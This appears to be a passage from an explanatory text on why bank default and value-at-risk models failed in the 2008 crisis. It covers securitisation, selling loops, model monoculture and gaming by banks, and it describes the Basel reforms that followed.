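*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that securitisation changed which borrowers received loans, in a way that default models could not detect. Hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the house's value, is easy to document and pass on. Soft information includes a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. It takes time to collect, and an investor who buys the loan cannot verify it. A lender that keeps its loans still benefits from collecting soft information, but a lender that sells them gets a price based on hard information alone, so it has little reason to collect anything more.

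Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and ask for similar loans. 900 of them have a 5% chance of defaulting and 100 have a 30% chance, but only an interview can tell them apart. A lender that interviews everyone and turns away the 100 risky applicants will have a default rate of 5%. If it stops interviewing and lends to all of them, the rate rises to 7.5%. The scores haven't changed, so a model fitted to the earlier loans will still predict 5%. In the loan-pool formula from the previous section, with an asset correlation of 0.05, the higher rate makes it about 24 times as likely that more than 20% of the loans default.

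The figures in this example are invented, but Rajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost half by 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to rely much more on hard information. The average credit score rose from 611 to 636, so a model that relied heavily on scores could have made the borrowers appear safer.

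Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for loans made from 2001 onward, and its errors grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, small down payments or little documentation of their income, for whom soft information should matter most. As a check, they fitted a model to an earlier part of the data and used it to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged close to zero, so the method did not always fail on new loans.

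Falling house prices probably account for part of the error, but the model also predicted too few defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues added the later change in house prices to the model and kept updating it with newer loans, about half of the error remained. That half is best read as an upper limit on the effect of lost soft information, because it would also include the effects of anything else missing from the data.

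The rating agencies' models had a similar error. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%.

### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of new government policies with statistical models of how people had behaved under old ones. If a new policy gives people reason to behave differently, the old relationships may no longer hold, however well they fit past data.

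For mortgages, the relationship between a credit score and the chance of default partly depended on what lenders did after looking at the score, and this changed when they could sell the loan. The 2015 journal version adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other information pointed to a worse borrower. A backtest on old loans wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the model was accurate for those loans. Rajan and colleagues warn that the same problem can undermine bank regulation that relies on default models, as the Basel II rules did.

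The weak point of their argument is the link to securitisation. They didn't know how many loans each lender sold, so they relied on the market-wide trend, but many other things changed in the same years. Their data also left out the loans that lenders kept, which would have made a useful comparison.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested whether default models also fail without the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied. They used millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, fitted models to each year's loans, and used each model to predict defaults in all the other years. Each model's accuracy fell quickly outside the year it was fitted to. This was also true after 2008, when that kind of securitisation had almost disappeared. Random forests, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees and can capture far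 more complicated patterns than the usual default models, had the same problem.

Kiefer and Mayock therefore find securitisation an unsatisfying explanation. They suggest instead that a borrower's characteristics have a changing relationship with later events, such as a job loss or a fall in the house's value. A small down payment is less dangerous if house prices are about to rise by 10% than if they are about to fall by 10%.

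Models can indeed fail without any change in securitisation, but this doesn't show that securitisation was harmless before 2007. General instability does not easily explain why the models' errors were already growing while house prices rose, or why they were larger for poorly documented loans. Securitisation and general instability probably both contributed to the errors in the early 2000s. Under either explanation, a model's good fit to past loans gives a bank only weak evidence about how well it will predict the next ones.

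### Which past to use

A bank still has to choose how long a window of past data to use. A short window adapts quickly but gives very noisy estimates, as simulations by Danielsson and Zhou showed, while a long one is less noisy but may describe a market that no longer exists. If volatility doubles, a historical simulation with a one-year window reaches 88% of the correct VaR after six months. With a five-year window, it reaches only 71% after a year, and losses still exceed the estimate on about 5% of days.

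The estimate can also depend heavily on whether the data window includes a crisis. Haldane computed a 90% VaR for UK banks from their share returns up to July 2007. When he extended the data into the crisis, the figures rose by almost 60% on average and more than doubled for some banks.

For loans, even the newest data are old. If a bank defines default as a failure to pay within two years, then at the end of 2006 it has complete results only for loans made by the end of 2004. Lending standards can change a lot in that time. (The same delay affects any record of harm from AI models, whose capabilities change with each release.)

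Mixing data from good and bad years is a natural compromise. Kiefer and Mayock found that it generally made the standard default models more stable but barely helped the random forests. The modeller must also decide how much weight to give the bad years, which amounts to estimating how likely they are to return. If each regime has occurred only once or twice, there is too little data to estimate that.

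Changing the data window cannot add a regime that has not yet occurred. Regulators later made banks calibrate their models to a period of past stress, which includes crises that a short window would have left out. But in early 2007, US mortgage data contained no period that combined large-scale subprime lending with a nationwide fall in house prices. A bank could still have estimated what a 20% fall in prices would do to its holdings, and the estimate would have been useful even though nobody could say how likely such a fall was.

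## How shared models and limits changed the risk they measured

Banks use historical simulation, fitted tails and GARCH to forecast how bad tomorrow's market might be, and all three assume that nothing the bank does will affect prices. This is reasonable for one small trader, but not when many large banks hold similar positions and have to sell them under the same conditions, because their sales move the prices that their models take as given.

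Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish between shocks that hit the financial system from outside and shocks that people inside it create or amplify. The second kind is endogenous risk, which arises when people react to what happens around them and their reactions change what happens. A roulette player can estimate the odds from past spins because bets don't affect the wheel, but a poker player has to think about what the others will do.

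Their main example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000 and then closed for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes a bridge slightly sideways about once a second. If a thousand people walk at random, their pushes mostly cancel, and the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when a bridge moves, everyone on it shifts their balance at the same moment, which makes it move more. In later tests by the engineers, the bridge hardly moved with up to 156 people on it, but ten more made the sway grow sharply. Nobody could have predicted this from a long record of quiet days with 150 people on the bridge.

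### The selling loop

Suppose ten banks each hold $100 billion of the same securities. Each has $5 billion of equity (the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) and has borrowed the other $95 billion. VaR is 5% of assets, or $5 billion, and each bank has a rule that its VaR must not exceed its equity. Now suppose volatility doubles before prices have fallen, raising VaR to 10% of assets. Each bank's $5 billion of equity then supports only $50 billion of assets, so every bank must sell half its securities.

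The banks' losses depend on how far their sales push down the price. Suppose the price falls by 0.2% for every tenth of their combined holdings that the banks sell. If only one bank had to sell half its securities, the price would fall by 0.1% and the bank would lose about $75 million. If all ten had to sell half, the price would fall by 1% and each bank would lose about $750 million, including $500 million on the securities it kept and about $250 million on those it sold as the price fell.

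That leaves each bank with $4.25 billion of equity, which supports $42.5 billion of assets. Each bank still holds $49.5 billion, so it must sell another $7 billion, and the price falls again. Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and the selling stops when each bank has about $42 billion of assets. By then it has lost 16% of its equity, although no borrower has defaulted.

The table shows where the selling stops if the price responds more strongly.

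| Price fall when the banks sell a tenth of their holdings | Total price fall | Assets left at each bank | Equity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | $42 billion | 16% |
| 0.4% | 2.7% | $32 billion | 36% |
| 0.6% | 4.6% | $22 billion | 57% |
| 0.8% | 7.1% | $11 billion | 79% |
| 1.0% | 10% | none | 100% |

In the last row, a rule meant to keep each bank solvent forces all ten banks to sell everything and leaves them with nothing. A bank's VaR doesn't include these losses because it is calculated as if neither the bank's trades nor everyone else's response to the same news affects prices.

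The example leaves out that falling prices also enter the banks' data and raise their estimates of volatility, which forces more sales. *When panic makes you blind* (2018) models banks that estimate risk and correlations from prices their own trading has moved, and finds that the strength of the feedback depends on how much they have borrowed and how they diversify. The example also leaves out some ways to stop the loop, such as banks raising new equity, which is hard in a crisis, or regulators relaxing the rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market.

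Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) model the loop mathematically in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. The financial institutions in their model care only about expected profit, but they must keep their VaR no higher than their capital. Other investors have no such limit and buy more as prices fall. Nobody in the model panics, so any amplification must come from the VaR limit.

The effect of the limit depends on how much capital the institutions have. When they have plenty, they absorb shocks, and prices are less volatile than news alone would make them. As capital runs down, a price fall makes them sell when they would otherwise have bought, and volatility rises far above what news alone would cause. Unrelated assets also begin to move together, because the same institutions are selling all of them. This would explain some of the loss of diversification in the crisis. But Danielsson and colleagues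 calibrated the model only roughly, so it shows how a VaR limit can amplify a shock, but not how much it did so in 2008.

Danielsson and colleagues also conclude that risk models underestimate risk in calm times and overestimate it in a crisis. But the banks' actual VaR was too high before June 2007 and too low afterwards. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Danielsson and colleagues are concerned with the danger that builds up while markets are calm, whereas a backtest checks VaR only against the next day's loss. A bank can overestimate tomorrow's loss and still miss the growing chance of a crash next year.

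### What banks did when VaR rose

If banks followed such a rule, they should have reduced their borrowing when VaR rose. Leverage is the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity, so

VaR ÷ equity = (VaR ÷ assets) × leverage

To keep the left side constant when VaR per dollar of assets doubles, a bank has to halve its leverage.

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested this on eight of the largest US banks and securities firms. VaR per dollar of assets stayed within a narrow band from 2001 to early 2007, then rose by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation. VaR relative to equity changed much less because the firms reduced their leverage, mainly by shrinking their balance sheets. Among US securities dealers from 1990 to 2012, debt rose or fell by almost as much as assets in a typical quarter, while equity hardly moved.

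This fits the rule well, but it doesn't show that the banks' own VaR limits caused the sales. In Adrian and Shin's theoretical explanation, lenders limit a bank's leverage to keep its chance of failure constant. When markets become more volatile, lenders demand more collateral for the same loan, and a bank that can't provide it has to sell assets. The bank's VaR would rise at the same time, so the data would look much the same even if nobody at the bank consulted the VaR figure.

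The daily figures in O'Brien and Szerszen's study also weaken the case for a strong loop driven by VaR, although the correlations between banks' VaR seem to support it. Before the crisis, the correlation between two banks' VaR ranged from −0.11 to 0.71, depending on the pair, and during the crisis from 0.58 to 0.82. Banks whose VaR rises together might well have to sell together.

But O'Brien and Szerszen attribute the high correlations between the banks' VaRs to all the banks updating them slowly, over months. Any two series that drift upwards over the same period are highly correlated, even if their daily changes are unrelated. The correlations between the banks' daily gains and losses were only −0.02 to 0.45 in the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore doubt that VaR adjusted in a way that could produce the strong feedback in the theory.

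Under historical simulation with a 500-day window, VaR rises by only about 8% in the first month after volatility doubles. A bank at a fixed VaR limit would need to sell about 7% of its holdings in that month, and about a third within six months. Buyers can absorb these gradual sales much more easily than a sudden sale of half its holdings.

Bank supervisors therefore have to weigh better forecasts against more forced sales. A model that responds quickly to volatility gives each bank a better forecast, as the GARCH results showed, but if every bank adopts it and keeps the same limits, they will all have to sell sooner and faster. The slow models that failed so many backtests may have prevented some forced sales.

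Earlier evidence also suggests that large banks didn't all hold the same positions. *Estimating Bank Trading Risk* (O'Brien and Berkowitz, 2007) used daily trading results from six large US banks between 1998 and 2003 to estimate each bank's exposure to exchange rates, interest rates, share prices and credit. The exposures were small on average and often had opposite signs, so a price move that hurt one bank could help another. Only interest-rate risk showed a common pattern. Correlations between the banks' VaR ranged from −0.81 to 0.99.

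Even so, all six banks had clusters of losses in the second half of 1998. The data also end before banks built up their largest holdings of super-senior tranches. O'Brien and Berkowitz measured exposure to broad markets, so they could have missed a shared position in one kind of security. VaR limits would not have forced anyone to sell those tranches early in the crisis, because many banks' models assigned them so little risk. Most plausibly, VaR contributed to a gradual contraction of bank lending and trading, and the faster feedback loops began elsewhere.

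### Funds that sold together

A selling loop needs only a common rule for when to sell, and such rules existed before VaR. In the 1980s many fund managers used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as their price falls and buying them back as it rises. It works for one fund as long as others are willing to buy. By October 1987, funds worth around $100 billion, or 3% of the US stock market, followed it formally. Danielsson and Shin, drawing on the official inquiry, report that the market fell by about 10% between 14 and 16 October. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares in that time, but they had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. They and others still had a great deal to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

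The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had a similar problem in 1998. It had bet that the prices of closely related bonds would converge, and its success had attracted many imitators, including trading desks at large banks. When some of these traders closed their positions, prices moved against the rest, whose lenders then demanded more collateral. Danielsson and Shin infer this feedback between sales and prices mainly from the pattern of prices, since they had no record of each trader's sales. Still, it explains why prices moved so far together in trades that had looked unrelated.

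The fund losses of August 2007 are a clearer case, because little other news could explain them. The funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have cancelled out. On 7 and 8 August the market moved relatively little, yet these funds lost heavily. For the month up to mid-August, newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds. Many cut their positions as prices moved against them, which added to the losses and made them miss part of the recovery on 10 August.

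In Khandani and Lo's account, the funds had been growing more vulnerable for years before the forced sale that set off the losses. As more money went into these strategies, competition reduced the profit on each trade. Funds borrowed more to keep up their returns, so a smaller price move was enough to force them to sell. When Khandani and Lo ran their simulated strategy on August 1998, a month of severe turmoil in other markets, it showed no sign of stress, so a fund that tested itself against that crisis would have been reassured.

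In later work with more detailed trading data, Khandani and Lo date a first burst of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to 6 August, from the market open until 1 p.m. They also found signs that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, began to withdraw on 8 August. This would have made each sale move prices further, as in the lower rows of the table above. In the journal version, they date the start of the episode to July and its end to late 2007, so the recovery on 10 August did not end the disruption.

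Khandani and Lo could not tell why the first seller sold. It may have received a margin call, decided to cut risk or closed a line of business. The episode shows that funds can end up with the same positions without sharing a model. The funds kept their methods secret from one another, but losses were worst where similar methods had produced similar holdings. Most funds apparently did not realise how crowded the strategy had become. A fund's own records would not have revealed the crowding, because the fund had always found buyers when it sold.

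### Model monoculture

Banks had more direct reasons to make the same mistakes. RiskMetrics gave everyone the same free volatilities and correlations. Three agencies rated most securitised loans, using versions of the same copula model. Historical simulations with windows of a few years all covered the same calm period. Capital rules set one confidence level and one holding period for every bank, and rewarded them all for holding AAA-rated securities. A model monoculture exists when many institutions depend on the same or similar models in this way, so that one error affects them all. (Firms that build on one AI model may have the same problem.)

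Different errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of N banks misjudges the risk of an asset by a random percentage with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two banks have correlation ρ. The average of their errors then has a standard deviation of

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If σ is 20% and the errors are independent, ten banks' errors average out to about 6%, because some banks hold too much of the asset and others too little. If ρ is 0.8, the figure is 18%, and even having a hundred banks would barely reduce it. Each bank's model is no worse than before, so a supervisor who checks the models one at a time will not notice the difference.

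During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR too often at every firm that O'Brien and Szerszen or the Senior Supervisors Group studied, which is evidence that the firms' models shared errors. But the use of similar VaR models across firms was less dangerous for a firm that had other ways to assess its risks, such as its own valuation model for super-senior tranches.

### Diversified banks that fail together

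Banks can also become more alike by diversifying. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010), Wolf Wagner showed that diversification can make each bank safer but also make banks more likely to fail at the same time.

Suppose two banks can invest in two assets, whose losses are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. Each bank has just enough capital to absorb a loss of 1.645 standard deviations on a portfolio that contains only one asset. If bank 1 holds only asset A and bank 2 holds only asset B, each has a 5% probability of failing, and the probability that both fail is 0.25%.

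Now both banks divide their money equally between A and B. The standard deviation of each portfolio falls by a factor of √2, so the same capital covers 1.645 × √2 = 2.326 standard deviations. Each bank's chance of failure drops to 1%. But the banks hold identical portfolios, so if one fails, the other does too.

| Holdings | A given bank fails | Both fail | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one asset | 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
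| Each holds 75% of one asset and 25% of the other | 1.9% | 0.43% | 2.9% |
| Each holds 50% of both | 1% | 1% | none |

(In the middle row, bank 1 holds mostly A and bank 2 mostly B.)

Full diversification makes a joint failure four times as likely as specialisation does, but the last row is still clearly the best if a joint failure does only twice the damage of a single one. The middle row becomes better once a joint failure does more than about five times as much damage. It could easily do that much, because no healthy bank would be left to buy a failed one or take over its customers. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Nicholas Beale and colleagues, 2011) makes a related argument that regulators should want banks to diversify in different ways, although each bank on its own would prefer the safest mix. VaR gives a bank no reason to choose the middle row, since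 its VaR is lowest when it holds half of each.

### Stress tests and published models

Supervisors can themselves lead banks to use the same models. Each year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large US banks would lose in a severe recession, and since 2020 the results have helped to set how much capital each bank must hold. For years the Fed kept many details of these models secret. In a 2013 speech, Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, explained that banks might otherwise copy the Fed's models and neglect their own, creating a "model monoculture" vulnerable to a single, common failure.

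Publishing a model can make it less accurate even if nobody copies it. Suppose two kinds of loan would both lose 10% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for one and 12% for the other. For a bank that holds equal amounts of both, the model predicts the correct total loss. If the Fed publishes the model, a bank can lower its capital requirement by switching to the loans with the 8% prediction. If all banks switch, the model will underestimate their losses by a fifth, and they will all hold the same kind of loan.

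Keshav Dogra and Keeyoung Rhee analyse a similar problem in *Stress Tests and Model Monoculture*, which considers stress tests where the supervisor publishes each bank's results. An imperfect test will fail some sound banks, so a bank has a reason to hold assets that the test rates favourably, even when other assets would suit it better. If enough banks do this, they all depend on the supervisor's model being right.

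Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a model they can't see, and banks object to capital requirements they can neither predict nor check. Several banking groups sued the Fed over this in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to seek public comment on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its supervision of banks, opposed the proposal and warned that it would make the tests easier to game. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models.

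The case for publishing the model is stronger if supervisors withhold the scenario until banks have chosen their holdings. A bank that knows only the model can't be sure which loans the test will treat leniently, but it can be much surer if it also knows the scenario.

Some uniformity is also hard to avoid. In 2009 Haldane proposed that the authorities set common scenarios, because results from different scenarios can't be compared. He also wanted a second round, in which supervisors would work out how banks' responses to the first, such as selling assets or refusing to lend, would affect everyone else, so the test would include the selling loop. But if every bank prepares for the same few scenarios, they may all neglect the same risks outside those scenarios.

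### Gaming the measure

A limit on VaR also gives traders a reason to look for risks that VaR misses. Suppose a trader charges $300,000 for a one-day contract that pays the buyer $50 million with a probability of 0.5%. The expected payout is $250,000, so the trade makes $50,000 on average. Its 99% VaR is zero because it loses money less than 1% of the time, but its 99% expected shortfall is about $25 million.

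Limits for each trading desk don't solve the problem. If three desks each sell one such contract, and the payouts are independent, every desk has a VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one contract pays out is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, so the three desks together have a VaR of about $49 million, while a bank that adds up its desks' VaRs would report zero.

UBS's super-senior tranches had a similar profile, although the Swiss investigation suggests that nobody there was deliberately gaming the measure. If a bank rewards profit and limits VaR, the positions that earn the most per dollar of VaR will tend to grow even if no trader intends it, and many of those positions will have underestimated risks.

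Banks could also choose the VaR figure they reported. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without deliberate underreporting, because they reduce banks' equity and cause more losses above VaR when models adjust slowly. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the Basel rules that abruptly changes how much a bank gains from underreporting, and the results pointed to a motive to save capital.

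The 1996 capital rule made this motive easy to understand. A bank that reports 75% of its true VaR should have about ten exceedances a year if its results are normally distributed. That raises its capital multiplier from 3 to 4, which cancels the saving, because 4 × 75% is 3. But the multiplier stops at 4, so a bank that reports half its true VaR would hold a third less capital than one that reports accurately, until its supervisor stopped accepting the model. The saving is also immediate, while the penalty comes only after the exceedances. That delay matters most to a bank already short of capital.

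Before June 2007, VaR at the large US banks was about twice as high as necessary, so underreporting can't have been universal. Banks with plenty of capital had little to gain from a lower VaR, and too many exceedances would have attracted their supervisors' attention. Begley and colleagues' finding is worrying because VaR became least reliable at the banks and times for which supervisors needed it most.

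Stress tests were even easier to soften, because banks wrote their own scenarios and no backtest could show that a scenario was too mild. A supervisor who received a reassuring result could not tell whether the bank was safe or had chosen an easy test. The banker who told UK officials that nobody had an incentive to run a severe test was describing this problem. When the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority later asked banks to test a scenario close to the crisis already under way, some said it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for their regulators. Haldane concluded that banks had used stress tests to manage regulation instead of risk, and called the practice "regulatory camouflage".

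## What regulators put in place of the old models

The crisis exposed several separate faults in banks' models. Regulators took about ten years to agree on fixes, most of which came from the Basel Committee.

| Fault | Main repair | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Data from calm years only | Calibrate the model to a period of stress | 2009 |
| Defaults and downgrades missing from VaR | A separate capital charge | 2009 |
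| No account of how large the losses beyond VaR are | Expected shortfall in place of VaR | 2016 |
| A ten-day horizon for assets that take months to sell | Horizons of up to 120 days | 2016 |
| Positions that the model leaves out or misprices | Tests of each trading desk | 2016 |
| Price records too thin to model | A separate charge based on a stress scenario | 2016 |
| Risk that any model may understate | Minimum requirements that a bank's own model cannot lower | 2010 and 2017 |

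The table has no row for forced selling. Some of these changes weaken the selling loop, but none requires a bank to include the effect of other banks' sales in its own loss estimate.

### Stressed VaR and the default charge

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) acknowledged that trading losses at most banks had been far larger than the capital the old rule required. It kept the VaR charge and added a second one for stressed VaR. A bank computes stressed VaR by applying data from a year of heavy losses, such as 2008, to its current positions. It then multiplies each VaR figure by a separate factor of at least 3 and adds the two results.

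For the portfolio of shares and bonds in the first section, the 1996 rule required about $1.77 million. If markets were twice as volatile in the stress year, the stressed part adds $3.53 million, for a total of $5.3 million. If current volatility then doubled, the old requirement would also double, but the new one would rise by only a third, to about $7.1 million, because the stressed part already reflects a crisis. A bank therefore has less reason to sell when markets become volatile, which was one of the Committee's stated aims. According to DerivSource, a study of the package's impact found that it would increase average capital requirements for trading by two to three times.

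The default charge covers a risk that a ten-day VaR mostly misses. A bond with a 0.3% chance of defaulting within a year has about a 0.01% chance of defaulting within ten trading days, which is far too low to affect a 99% VaR. The new charge uses a one-year horizon and a 99.9% confidence level, so the same bond's chance of default is high enough to count. It also covers losses from rating downgrades.

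The Committee did not trust banks to model the risk of securitised loans. With a limited exception for some actively traded credit products, it set fixed capital charges for them, like those for loans that a bank keeps. Under the standard formula, an AAA-rated tranche required capital of 1.6% of its value, or 3.2% if it was backed by other tranches. At 3.2%, UBS's $50 billion of super-senior tranches would have required $1.6 billion of capital, but the bank wrote them down by $21.7 billion. The charge also still depended on the credit rating. If agencies cut a tranche backed by other tranches from AAA to BBB, its charge rose from 3.2% to 18%, but probably after much of the damage had happened.

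### Expected shortfall over longer horizons

The 2009 package patched the old rule. The Committee then replaced that rule with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), published in January 2016 and revised in January 2019. The trading book contains the positions a bank holds to trade, while loans it means to keep belong to the banking book.

Under the Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, banks with approved models use 97.5% expected shortfall instead of 99% VaR. If losses are normally distributed, the two measures are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. For a fat-tailed Student t distribution with a tail index of 3, they are 2.91 and 2.62 standard deviations, so the switch alone raises measured risk by about 11%.

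Critics object that expected shortfall is harder to estimate, since it depends on the sizes of the few largest losses. Danielsson and Zhou's simulations confirm this when both measures use the same confidence level, but not at the levels Basel chose. Defenders reply that expected shortfall is harder for traders to manipulate. The $50 million contract from the previous section, which had a VaR of zero, has a 97.5% expected shortfall of nearly $10 million. If three desks each sell one, their figures add up to about $29 million, the same as for the three contracts together, so splitting the trade between desks no longer hides any risk.

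The reply is convincing for a contract whose odds the bank knows. It is much weaker when a bank uses historical simulation, because a loss that isn't in the historical record raises neither value-at-risk nor expected shortfall. UBS's tranches would have had an expected shortfall close to zero too.

The new rule also drops the assumption that a bank can sell or hedge everything within ten days. It assigns a horizon of 10 days to the shares of large companies, 60 days to the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, and 120 days to some other credit risks. The bank first calculates expected shortfall over ten days and then scales it up:

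ES = √( Σⱼ ES₁₀(j)² × (hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁)/10 )

The horizons h₁ to h₅ are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days, and h₀ is zero. ES₁₀(j) is the ten-day expected shortfall when only the prices and rates with a horizon of at least hⱼ move. Suppose a portfolio of large-company shares and risky corporate bonds has a ten-day expected shortfall of $100 million, or $60 million if only the bonds' extra yields move. The result is

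√(100² + 60² × (1 + 2 + 2)) = $167 million

For a position exposed only to a 120-day risk, the risk figure is √12 (about 3.5) times the ten-day figure. Longer horizons address the mistake UBS made when it assumed it could sell its AAA securities within a month. But the formula still relies on the old shortcut of scaling risk by the square root of time.

Expected shortfall must also reflect the worst 12 months for the bank's current portfolio since at least 2007. Many prices have no record that long, so the bank runs the stress calculation on a reduced set of prices and rates with long enough records. On recent data, the reduced set must give at least 75% of the expected shortfall that the full set gives. If the reduced set gives $400,000 in the stress year and $160,000 on recent data, and the full set gives $200,000 on recent data, the bank multiplies $400,000 by 200/160 and reports $500,000.

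The Committee also reduced the credit for diversification it had granted in 1996. A bank now calculates expected shortfall twice, once with its own correlations and once by adding up separate figures for shares, interest rates and the other classes of risk, and averages the two results. For the shares and bonds in the first section, the results are about $187,000 and $234,000 under a normal distribution, and the average is about $210,000. Averaging halves the effect of an error in the estimated correlation. The minimum multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5, presumably because it now applies to a figure that already includes a crisis.

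### Tests of each trading desk

A bank used to need approval only for its model as a whole. Under the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, each trading desk must also qualify, and a desk that fails must use the regulators' standard formula, which usually requires more capital.

In a backtest over 12 months, a desk can have at most 12 exceedances of the 99% VaR and 30 of the 97.5% VaR. These limits are generous, since an accurate model would average two or three exceedances of the 99% VaR and about six of the 97.5% VaR. A model with three times as many exceedances of the 99% VaR as an accurate one would still stay within the limit of 12 about 96% of the time. At the crisis rates of the five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study, only banks 2 and 4 would have exceeded that limit, though those rates are for whole banks, not individual desks.

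Regulators kept the old zones for the backtest of the whole bank, with a multiplier that rises from 1.5 to 2. Banks must now count exceedances twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had without trading that day, and report the larger count.

As in 1996, supervisors don't test the figure that sets capital. That figure is now expected shortfall, but both backtests check VaR. Counting the days when losses exceed VaR can test a quantile, but it can't show whether an average of large losses is right. A year also has only about six days with losses beyond the 97.5% quantile, which is too few for a reliable average.

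The other desk test, profit and loss attribution, checks for risks missing from the model. Each day the bank calculates the desk's gain or loss twice, once with the risk model and once with the systems that produce its accounts. After 250 days, it compares the two sets of results. A desk passes comfortably if the rank correlation between them is above 0.80 and their distributions differ by less than 0.09 at every point. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distributions differ by more than 0.12 at any point.

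This test would catch a desk that prices a security with ten inputs but models only six. Like the backtest, it would miss a stale price, because neither series moves until the bank marks the position down.

The Committee accepts that nobody can check the default charge this way. A one-year loss at the 99.9% level should occur once in a thousand years, and MAR33 states that robust direct backtesting "will not be possible". Banks must instead use stress tests and vary their assumptions, and they must include events worse than any in the historical record. They still have to calculate the charge, and some of its inputs have fixed limits, such as a minimum default probability of 0.03% a year even for the safest borrowers.

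### When a price record is too thin to model

The most unusual part of the new framework is a legal test of whether a bank has enough data to model a risk. It appears in the Basel Committee's *MAR31 Internal models approach* and works as follows:

1. The bank lists its risk factors, the market prices and rates that affect the value of its positions. If it uses a factor to price a position but leaves it out of the risk model, it must justify this to its supervisor.
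2. For each factor, the bank counts real prices. These come from its own trades, from verifiable trades between unrelated parties, or from quotes at which a dealer had committed to trade. Only one price a day counts, and valuations made for collateral do not count at all.
3. Each quarter, the factor must pass one of two thresholds. The bank needs either at least 24 real prices in a year, with no 90-day period in the past 12 months that has fewer than four, or at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months.
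4. The bank must then show that its data are good enough. They must not understate volatility, the bank must update them at least monthly, and any substitute series must closely resemble the real thing.
5. A factor that fails is non-modellable and may not enter the expected shortfall model. The bank instead calculates its loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the standard for modelled risks, over a horizon of at least 20 days.
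6. If the bank can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. For a bond it owns, that is the bond's entire value.

The separate charges allow for little diversification. Except for charges on some risks specific to single companies, the bank must combine them as if each pair had a correlation of 0.36. Two charges of $10 million combine to $16.5 million, compared with $14.1 million if they were independent.

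Step 4 addresses the practice of giving super-senior tranches the price history of AAA corporate bonds. The thresholds in step 3 are cruder. In a year with 24 prices, a bank would expect to see less than one move beyond the 97.5% quantile, so 24 prices can be enough to show that a market exists but are too few to measure its extremes. The thresholds also don't test whether the record includes the kind of event that matters, so a mortgage security that traded every fortnight through 2006 would have passed. The Committee did not rely on the count for securitised products, which had done the most damage in 2008. MAR31 bars these products from internal models altogether.

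The second threshold also has a gap, because a factor that traded every day and then stopped would still have 100 prices in its record for about seven months after the market froze, although a supervisor could exclude it under step 4. A general freeze could also make many factors fail at every bank at once, and capital requirements would jump in the middle of a crisis. MAR31 therefore lets supervisors keep such factors in the model in extraordinary circumstances, including a "major regime shift", as long as this doesn't help to reduce capital requirements. This prevents more forced selling, but banks may go on using a model just when its data have become irrelevant.

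The test still has advantages. A supervisor can apply it without judging the bank's statistics, and the result has a definite consequence. A bank with poor data must also hold more capital, whereas under VaR a position without a price history could look riskless. This gives the bank a reason to find better data or hold less of the asset.

### Limits that need no loss distribution

The leverage ratio, part of the Basel III agreement of 2010, requires a bank to hold high-quality capital equal to at least 3% of its total exposure, however risky or safe its assets are. Under this rule, UBS would have needed $1.5 billion of capital for its super-senior tranches, even though its own systems measured their risk as close to zero. That capital would have covered only a small part of the eventual loss. But UBS earned little on each dollar of tranches, so having to hold capital against every dollar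 would have made such a large position less attractive.

The leverage ratio requires the same capital for government bonds as for junk bonds, so a bank limited mainly by this ratio has an incentive to buy junk bonds. The ratio works best alongside a risk-based rule, because each compensates for some of the other's weaknesses.

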